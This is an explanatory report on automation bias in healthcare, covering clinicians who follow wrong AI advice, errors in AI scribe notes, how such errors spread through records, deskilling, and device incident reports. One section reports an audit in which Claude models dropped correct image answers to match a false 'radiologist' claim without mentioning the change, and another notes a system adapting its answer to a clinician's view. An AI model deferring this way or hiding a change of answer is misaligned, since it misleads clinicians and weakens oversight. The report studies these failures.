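The way advice is presented can change how often people follow it without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants followed 67.8% of right advice with one display and 77.4% with another, but the share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%, a loss about as large as the gain. In a prescribing experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), however, explanations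 did not significantly increase adherence beyond the effect of the AI's suggestion alone. Some participants thought the AI's reasons were physiologically implausible.

A direct warning about reliability looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), physicians who saw one scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

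### How much experience protects an expert

The largest losses appeared in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

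| Radiologists | Right grade when the suggestion was right | Right grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When a suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers resisted it more than twice as often as inexperienced readers, but they still gave the wrong grade more than half the time. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow suggestions that overstated the danger. In a clinic, that mistake can send a healthy patient for further tests.

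Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025). Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on brain scans, and an AI system raised false alarms on some of the scans. For those scans, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The study had few readers, so it is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune, but it agrees with the pattern in mammography.

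The wider literature is less consistent. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a scoping review, covers 11 studies of how expertise affects clinicians' responses to AI. In four, experts followed the AI less often than novices did, and the other seven showed no clear relationship.

The most skilled experts can even lose the most accuracy when they use advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) cites an older analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. With the software, the share of cancers found rose by 1.6 percentage points among the readers who were worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but fell by 14.5 points among the six best readers. An expert who is usually right has more right answers to lose and less to gain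 from help, so skill can limit how often a person follows bad advice without limiting the net damage.

### Do experts give way because the adviser is a machine?

The term "automation bias" implies that people trust machines too much. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this by giving 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine the same chest X-rays and advice. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each participant saw eight cases, two of them with wrong advice.

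Wrong advice substantially lowered accuracy in both groups of doctors, and labeling the advice as AI-generated made no significant difference. The radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it, but they relied on it just as much. Asking experts whether they trust an AI system is therefore a poor way to predict how much they will rely on its advice.

When given wrong advice twice, 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis both times and 28% rejected the advice both times. For the other doctors, the figures were 42% and 17%. Gaube and colleagues call the first group susceptible and the second critical. But with only two cases each, the radiologists' results are close to what would happen if each radiologist had a 50% chance of rejecting the advice each time. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible.

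Gaube and colleagues think that doctors anchor on a suggested diagnosis and then look for features that fit it. The wrong advice was especially damaging on X-rays where the abnormality lay behind the heart or at the top of a lung, where doctors often overlook it.

Fluent writing may add to this effect, because an LLM can state a wrong diagnosis in confident prose that reads like a colleague's note. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this concern plausible, but the studies it found had not tested it directly. The advice that misled the mammogram readers was only a grade, so wrong advice can mislead experts without fluent prose.

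Time pressure is another likely contributor. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, cite earlier studies in which rushing and complex tasks increased over-reliance, and the review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* also lists time pressure as a risk. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because Qazi's physicians had more than 12 minutes per case and the radiologists who used GPT-4 had no upper time limit.

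Experts also do not always sense that something is wrong. Gaube's participants were less confident when their diagnosis was wrong, which might have prompted a second look. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026), clinicians reached the right diagnosis in 62.5% of cases when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy.

Seeing the results of their decisions may not correct experts' mistakes either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), physicians treated a fictitious disease with the help of an AI that wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment and others as less sensitive. According to DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026), the treatment worked moderately well for both groups in the first experiment and for neither in the second. In both experiments, physicians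 judged it more effective for the patients the AI had labelled highly sensitive.

The lead researcher, Aranzazu Viñas, attributes this partly to a causal illusion, the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated. A doctor who treats mostly "sensitive" patients will see many recover after treatment and have few untreated patients for comparison. The task was much simpler than real practice, where doctors know far more about each patient. The physicians also did not know whether anyone had validated the AI, and may reasonably have assumed someone had.

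### Child-welfare screeners who overrode wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began giving screeners at its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls, to help them decide whether to investigate a family. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home scored 18 or more, the system labelled the investigation mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

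A technical fault then corrupted some of the data used to calculate the scores. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were much too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared the screeners' decisions with both the displayed and the corrected versions.

The screeners took the tool into account without following it blindly. Among calls that the corrected score placed in the mandatory group, they investigated 58% before the tool arrived and 71% afterwards. Of the calls displayed with a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Calls that belonged in the mandatory group were about as likely to lead to an investigation even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low.

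Investigators' findings in the families' homes supported those decisions. Among investigated families in the same band of scores, more than half of those with underestimated scores later received services, compared with 15% of the others.

Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high, so they were better at protecting children the tool had missed than at sparing families unnecessary investigations. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those that should not have had the label. Needing a supervisor's approval may have discouraged them from declining to investigate. Below the top scores, there was little sign that they noticed overestimates.

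De-Arteaga and colleagues give two main reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners could still consult the call and the county's records, which held the right data even when the score was based on wrong data. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unknown whether staff who had always worked with the score would do as well.

Radiologists can also see the original image, and many trained without AI, so neither reason fully explains why the mammogram readers did so much worse. One difference is that screeners had the caller's account, which the score did not include, while a radiologist and an AI system usually judge the same picture. A record of earlier abuse is also harder to misread than a faint shadow on an X-ray.

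The two kinds of study also measure different things. No screener recorded a decision before seeing the score, so RSR cannot be calculated, and the corrected score is only a prediction. Some screeners may have reached the right decision from the call alone, without realising that the score was wrong. The findings are still good evidence that experts in real work do not always follow wrong advice. The Kenyan clinicians who failed to act on correct red alerts made the opposite error, under-reliance.

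### How closely planted errors resemble real ones

Real AI errors tend to occur on hard problems, which experts often struggle with too, whereas an experimenter can plant an error in any case, even an easy one. Working alone, Chanda's physicians were right on 73% of the decisions CORA got right, but on only 52% of those it got wrong. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines an AI model that gave good advice overall but did worse on complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. On such cases, physicians without advice chose the best treatment only 47.1% of the time.

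Trials with planted errors therefore probably overstate how often wrong advice replaces a right answer. They may also understate how hard real errors are to catch, since their designers may choose errors that a trained doctor could identify.

Planted errors are also unusually common. Advice was wrong in half the cases for Qazi's second group and in 30% of the main set of mammograms, compared with 12.5% of decisions in Chanda's experiment. In that experiment, physicians lost a right answer because of wrong advice in 17 of 736 decisions (2.3%). If CORA had been wrong half the time and physicians had reacted the same way, that share would have been about 9%.

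Experts in a trial with many planted errors may grow suspicious after noticing several of them. An expert whose system errs once in a hundred cases has little reason to be on guard. The trial may therefore underestimate the share of wrong recommendations that experts accept in practice.

These experiments could overstate or understate how often wrong advice misleads experts in practice. Participants know that no patient will suffer, so they may check the advice less carefully than they would at work. But a doctor with a full waiting room may check even less carefully than the participants do.

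## How does one wrong output spread through a workflow?

A wrong output spreads when someone saves it in a record and later readers and systems treat it as fact. In recent studies, AI note-taking tools made errors in a large share of drafts, and clinicians corrected some of them before signing. It is much less clear how often the remaining errors harm patients. Adding a second checker can help less than expected, because it often misses the same errors as the first. Experts may also lose some of the skill they need for checking, though the evidence is mixed.

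### From tonsillitis to a diabetes screening

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes how a healthy London man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening after going to hospital with severe tonsillitis.

His general practice used Annie, an AI tool from the company Anima Health that suggests summaries and codes for incoming documents. Around the time of the hospital visit, a summary generated by Annie appeared in his record. It left out the tonsillitis and listed chest pain, probable angina, type 2 diabetes and several drugs with their doses, none of which was correct. It gave the hospital's address as "Health Hospital" on "Care Road" in "Health City".

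The practice required a person to review every document. According to Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, the reviewer spotted the mistake and started correcting it, but got distracted and saved the original version. The man then received a screening invitation, presumably because his record falsely listed diabetes. The day after he opened it, he had a routine blood test, where a nurse questioned the diagnosis and went through the record with him.

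Noble called this a one-off human error. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such errors are fairly inevitable when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries. Both can be right, because with only one check between the AI and the record, one human error was enough to let an inaccurate summary through.

The man came to little harm, partly because he was awake and could say that his record was wrong. Similar chains of failures have occurred in other fields, including the one that led to the strike on Minab in Iran.

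### Missing and outdated input

Anima did not answer Nolan's questions, so the cause of the false summary is unknown. The made-up address looks like placeholder text. The hospital's letter may not have reached the AI model properly, leading the model to invent an example.

Other medical AI tools do fill gaps this way. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on 142 recorded or scripted consultations without giving them any patient records. Some notes contained invented identities and dates. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, or 24.8% if invented identities and dates are excluded. A link to the patient's record might therefore have fixed about a fifth of the faulty notes.

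A draft can also turn old information into a current instruction. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI* (2026), clinicians describe a case in which a patient talked about past cancer care and the draft advised continuing chemotherapy. A link to the patient's record might not prevent this error, and could cause it if the record is out of date.

### How often AI-drafted notes are wrong

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians tried a scribe in 2024 and assessed 356 of their own drafts. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report the results:

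| Problem | Share of drafts |
|---|---|
| Something important was missing | 18.0% |
| The AI had invented something | 11.5% |
| The AI had misattributed or wrongly included something from the visit | 9.3% |
| Any error that posed a serious risk if nobody corrected it | 5.3% |

The serious errors included a false statement that the patient had diabetes and an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not proposed. The physicians were volunteers and early adopters, so they may not be typical, and the tool is now two years old.

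In more recent tests, Ontario's auditor general found that nine of 20 AI scribes fabricated information in simulated consultations and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, according to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). These figures, reported in May 2026, count the products that made each error, not how often each product makes it. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that they apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

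The measured error rate also depends heavily on how errors are counted. Fox and colleagues had one AI model search for possible errors and a panel of two models try to refute each important one. An independent clinician agreed with all 12 confirmed errors in a sample. But when the researchers re-reviewed about a fifth of the notes under different standards, the share with a verified failure ranged from 28% to 97%. A hospital therefore cannot choose the safer of two scribes by comparing error rates from different studies.

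Notes written by people are also imperfect. A companion study, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Most in the first collection were missing facts, some of which a clinician may have left out for brevity.

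### What clinicians correct

A clinician who reviews a draft starts from the AI's version of the visit. In the Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of notes unedited. The average for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so leaving a note unedited is not necessarily careless. The share of words changed is also a poor measure of safety, because a physician might change three words to remove a false diagnosis and 30 to tidy a paragraph.

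In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) analysed 713 edits in 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Tests and other orders featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30%, medication in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Only 7% concerned language and style, so clinicians clearly do more than polish the prose. But the sample included only notes that someone had edited. The researchers also compared the drafts with the final notes, not with the conversations, so they could not detect errors that clinicians had overlooked.

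Fox and colleagues cite an experiment with planted errors in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, even though an omission leaves nothing on the page to question. Clinicians who were in the room can also draw on their memory of the conversation, which later readers lack.

### How a record makes a guess look certain

A note can misstate how someone knows a fact, as well as the fact itself. Two of the three scribes in *One note in three* wrote up telephone consultations as if the clinician had physically examined the patient. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the draft had a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Later readers would probably give an examination finding more weight than a patient's description over the phone.

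Drafts may also sound too sure. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when clinicians replaced parts of a draft, they added words of uncertainty more often than they removed them. Only 4.1% of edits at Irvine changed how certain a statement sounded. Clinicians make the same mistake in their own notes. In one of the public collections, a note recorded "I think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis.

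In the London case, the man's full record labelled the summary as generated by Annie, but nothing in the screening invitation indicated where the diagnosis had come from.

### Later readers and later systems

The next clinician usually has the note but not the conversation behind it, and has little reason to doubt a diagnosis that a colleague has apparently confirmed. Errors in records can affect care whether a person or an AI made them. In a survey of 1,800 adults in England, nearly one in four had found mistakes in their records. *Quarter of patients 'have found errors in their medical records'* (Campbell, 2025) reports that patients had missed tests, been refused care or received medication they did not need because of such mistakes.

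The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a warning from the watchdog Healthwatch England that patients are often the ones who notice the scribes' errors. In one case, a scribe replaced the prescribed drug with one that had a similar name. Patients are a valuable check because they know things that did not come from the record. But many never read their records, and some would not recognise a mistake.

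Another AI system can also use the record as input. Digital Health News' *Doctors raise safety concerns about AI discharge summary tool* describes a tool at a London hospital trust that extracts diagnoses and test results from medical records to help write discharge letters. If such a tool copies a false diagnosis, the family doctor has a letter and a hospital record that agree. They look like two separate sources, but both depend on the same entry.

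Developers also use records to train and test new systems. If the clinician's note is the answer key, a scribe scores higher for repeating a false diagnosis in the note than for correctly leaving it out. Fox and colleagues warn that if scribes were scored against the two public collections, the answer key would contain 7 to 11 material errors per note.

One false diabetes diagnosis among millions of records would barely affect a new system trained on them, but an AI scribe that makes the same mistake in thousands of notes could affect it much more. This last link has the least support because none of these studies followed an actual AI error from a note into another system and on to a patient.

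### Errors that remain after the AI is gone

An error can also spread through people's habits. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) asked volunteers to diagnose a fictitious disease from images of dark and light cells. The rule was simple. For half the volunteers, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones. A simulated AI was usually right but always wrong about one type of sample, which had 60% of one color and 40% of the other.

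In the second experiment, 199 people classified 60 samples, and about half of the people had the AI's advice. Everyone then classified 25 more samples without advice. On the type of sample the AI always got wrong, the advised group made errors 35% of the time, compared with 6% for the unadvised group. Once the advice stopped, the advised group still made errors 18% of the time, compared with 5% for the other group. They also tended to repeat the AI's bias on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer.

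In a third experiment, the effect was even more persistent. The error rate was 37% with the AI and 33% after it was switched off, a difference that could be due to chance. Practising alone first gave no protection, as the error rate for people who did so rose from 7% to 37% once they received the AI's advice. Yet about 81% of participants said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

The volunteers were not doctors, had just learned the task, and went straight from one phase to the next. An experienced clinician has much more knowledge to use, and the effect may fade within days. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people can learn an AI's error, but weak evidence of how often experts do.

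A follow-up study, *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), found that warnings reduced the inherited errors, but people who received both a warning and the AI's advice still made more errors than people who worked without AI. A hospital that withdraws a faulty tool may therefore also need to retrain its staff.

### When one AI system checks another

AI checkers could review far more notes than people can, but they can miss errors, especially omissions. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs for an AI judge that compares a note with the transcript. They gave each judge pairs of notes that differed by a single error and recorded how often it gave the flawed note a lower score. The judges did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance would give 50%.

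An AI system can also drop a right answer when another source contradicts it. Roy and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with 20 yes-or-no questions about medical images. Four of Anthropic's Claude models first answered from the image alone. The researchers then gave them a false finding, either as the output of an image-analysis tool that the model could call, or as a sentence attributed to a radiologist. The table covers only the questions that each model had first answered correctly:

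| Model | Right at first | Wrong after the false tool result | Wrong after the false "radiologist" claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 15 | 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 6 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 3 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 13 | 1 | 10 |

Opus 5 almost never accepted the tool's false findings but usually accepted those of the supposed radiologist. It may have ignored the tool, because in 16 of 18 cases it gave the same answer whether the tool's finding was true or false. A checker that ignores the tool avoids passing on its errors but also gains nothing from its correct findings.

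The models' explanations almost never mentioned the conflict. In one case, Opus 5 first described the diaphragm's dome shape as normal. After the false claim, it described the dome shape as lost, in agreement with the radiologist. A doctor who read only the second explanation would think that two readers had independently reached the same conclusion.

The audit was a small pilot, and the claims differed in more than their source. The radiologist's claim always appeared in the conversation, while the tool's appeared only if the model called the tool. Sonnet 5 called it in eight of its 15 cases, so some of its apparent resistance came from cases where the false finding never appeared. The results therefore do not show that the word "radiologist" made the difference, but they do show that a model can abandon a right answer without leaving any trace of the change.

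### Why adding checkers can disappoint

Suppose a workflow produces 100 errors and the first checker misses 20 of them. If a second, independent checker misses 20% of those, 4 errors get through. But if the second checker has seen the first checker's result and misses 80% of the 20, 16 get through.

Testing each checker separately may not reveal the problem. In both cases below, the second checker misses 20 of the 100 errors overall:

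| Second checker | Missed among the 80 the first caught | Missed among the 20 the first missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Influenced by the first result | 4 | 16 | 20 |

Only the errors in the third column reach the patient. A hospital that tested the two checkers separately would conclude that each catches 80% of errors and might expect the pair to catch 96%, but the influenced pair catches 84%.

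Adding more checkers of the same kind is a poor remedy. If each one misses 80% of the errors that remain, it takes eight more after the first checker to match one independent check.

Hiding the first result from the second checker helps, but two people who never communicate can still miss the same errors. Suppose 20 of the 100 errors are hard, and each checker misses 80% of those but only 5% of the other 80. Each checker still misses 20 errors overall, but even when they work separately, about 13 errors get past both, nearly all of them hard. For two AI judges, the hard errors could be omissions.

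Adding a second checker can let more errors through if the first becomes less careful. Suppose the first checker missed 20 errors when working alone but now misses 30. If the second checker misses 80% of those 30, 24 errors get through instead of 20.

The numbers above are invented, but *One note in three* reports a real case in which a second opinion changed little. Adding a second AI model and a tiebreaker to the stricter reviewer changed the share of notes with a verified failure by only one percentage point. Changing the reviewers' instructions had a far larger effect, raising the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

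The best check in the London case came from a nurse who could ask the patient, and so had information that the AI summary had not shaped. An AI system that sees the clinician's opinion first lacks that independence. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found that such a system may adapt its answer to match the clinician's.

### Loss of skill

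Relying on AI also causes harm more slowly, by making experts worse at the task itself. They then miss more when the AI is unavailable and are less able to notice when it is wrong.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced such software, counting only colonoscopies done without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%) in the three months before and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31%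 lower after adjustment for other factors.

The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. The patients may have differed between the two periods, or the season or some other trend may have affected detection. Also, after doctors began using the software, they used it for only some patients. If the patients examined without it were less likely to have adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before.

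A Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
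|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors' higher final rate partly reflects which of them did the most colonoscopies in the last phase. After adjustment for this, their odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as before the AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Both ranges include some loss, but not one as large as the Polish estimate.

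Both studies could be right, because Budzyń's team measured unassisted work while the doctors were still using AI for other patients, whereas the Norwegian team measured it after the AI was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. That would reassure a hospital that stops using AI more than one that uses it every day and has to manage when the system fails.

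A Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues (2026) found no decline in doctors' detection without AI assistance after AI was introduced. Doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster, while those who found few showed no significant change. The study ran for three years, so improvement from ordinary practice may have hidden some loss of skill.

A different concern with trainees is that they may never acquire a skill that AI performs for them. The Norwegian results do not settle this. The inexperienced doctors' first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, and some of them might have improved in that time without AI. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A Polish study, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), reports that doctors who had trained with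 AI later scored better on measures of quality when working independently. But the study looked back at only six doctors, so the difference may come from the individuals rather than from how they trained.

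## What harm to patients has been traced to AI advice?

Patients have suffered strokes and other serious injuries in operations where surgeons used AI-assisted devices, but the public evidence does not show whether the AI caused them. Some prediction tools have performed badly in hospitals, and LLMs still make potentially dangerous recommendations in tests, mostly by leaving out something the patient needs, but neither finding shows how many patients were injured. Nobody knows how often AI advice harms patients, because incident reports rarely show what the AI displayed, whether the clinician followed it and what would have happened otherwise.

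### Injuries during sinus surgery

The most serious allegations concern the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that TruDi would use machine learning. According to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a republished Reuters investigation, the FDA received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury in the roughly three years TruDi was on the market before the change. Since then, the FDA has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were hurt.

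Most of the injury reports allege that TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both stroke patients are suing in Texas, and both were operated on by the same surgeon, a paid consultant for Acclarent. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". The other suit alleges that Acclarent accepted a target of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not verify either claim, because a court order keeps the records confidential.

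Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. It also says no credible evidence connects the AI to any injury.

The FDA received roughly nine times as many reports per year after the change, which is a good reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the change caused the injuries. If surgeons also used TruDi nine times as often, the rate of reports per operation stayed the same. The AI feature that Acclarent advertised identifies parts of the anatomy and plans the shortest valid path between two points, which is not what most of the injury reports are about. A fault in tracking the instrument could make the screen show the wrong position even if the AI worked perfectly. To tell a tracking fault from an AI fault, an investigator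 would need a log of what the screen showed and evidence of where the instrument really was.

### What device reports can show

Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed with the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products. Only about 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming, and many of the others may have nothing to do with AI.

Some reports attribute errors directly to the AI but describe no injury. At least 16 alleged that Medtronic's implanted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event, that some of the others were data display problems, and that no patient was harmed. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasound scans, mislabelled fetal body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did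 not indicate a safety issue.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, in a database that classed 857 of them as malfunctions, 84 as injuries and two as deaths. In both deaths, a family member called the manufacturer but did not indicate that the device was to blame. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Their makers may sell more devices or report problems more diligently, so these counts don't show that the two products are the most dangerous.

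Other reviews used different lists of devices and reached different totals. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 489 events, including 30 injuries and one death. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an older analysis of 266 reports, 16% of which described actual harm.

The reports often lack basic facts. None of the 943 included the location of the event, 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. The reporting form also suits broken equipment better than bad advice. Babic and colleagues point out that it has no good category for a model that works well on average but poorly for one group of patients, or for one that gets worse as the patient population changes.

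US law requires manufacturers, importers and health facilities to report certain events involving medical devices. Manufacturers must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Individual clinicians can choose whether to report. But even required reports depend on someone suspecting the device. A radiologist who accepts a false all-clear from an AI system has no reason to report it at the time, and when the cancer appears a year later, it may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

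Recalls give some idea of how many problems the reports miss. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled by their manufacturers. For 22 of the 43, a search found no matching report in the FDA database and no safety notice in 18 European countries. The most common problem among recalled devices was use in ways the manufacturer did not expect (12 devices), followed by faults in the software's operation (11). A recall does not mean that anyone was hurt, but these figures suggest that studying the algorithm alone would miss many of the problems.

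### The Epic sepsis model

A prediction tool can fail patients without a malfunction that a device report would capture. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several outside teams, including one led by Andrew Wong in 2021, then found that it performed poorly.

Performance is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. One likely weakness was that the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often suspects an infection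 already, so the warning could come too late to be useful.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. It beat the first version at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. For a fair comparison between sites, the researchers set each alert threshold at the level that caught 60% of sepsis cases:

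| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Among 1,000 Michigan patients, about 41 would develop sepsis. The model would flag 25 of them and miss 16, and would also flag about 163 patients without sepsis. A hospital can catch more cases by lowering the threshold, but this also causes more false alarms. It can't safely copy another hospital's setting either, because at Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan.

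These results also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of evaluation and before a blood count was available, because Epic recommends ignoring the model's scores at that stage. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site.

None of this shows that the model injured anyone, because the study did not measure how staff responded to the alerts, and a nurse may notice a patient whom the model missed. When the second version was right, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or relevant tests, which could save lives. The model could also lead to deaths if staff treat the absence of an alert as reassurance, or start ignoring alerts because most are false. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the weaker first version.

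Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe failures in other deployed tools. One used health spending as a stand-in for medical need and systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. A risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration produced more false positives over time. In both cases, researchers measured the model's errors but did not trace injuries to them.

### What patient-safety organisations report

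ECRI, an independent US patient-safety organisation, put AI first on two of its lists for 2026. *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* describes one list. The other, *Top 10 Patient Safety Concerns 2026*, starts with the "AI diagnostic dilemma", the concern that unchecked dependence on AI could increase diagnostic errors and weaken clinicians' reasoning.

These rankings are expert judgments about what deserves attention, and they do not mean AI injures more patients than any other hazard. According to Advisory Board's *ECRI names the top 10 patient safety concerns* (2026), staff and the public proposed topics for the patient-safety list, and a panel reviewed the evidence. Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports that, for the chatbot hazard, ECRI tested only general chatbots, not products built for healthcare.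 One chatbot wrongly approved an equipment placement that could have burned a patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *ECRI flags misuse of AI chatbots as a top health tech hazard*.

An ECRI survey comes closer to measuring what reaches patients. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) reports the answers of 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. About 31% had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was incorrect or misleading. About 9%, or 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision, and 35% were unsure. The survey cannot produce a rate of harm because each of those 11 people could have known of one error or many. The 35% may be its most informative figure, because these leaders are responsible for knowing whether such errors occur.

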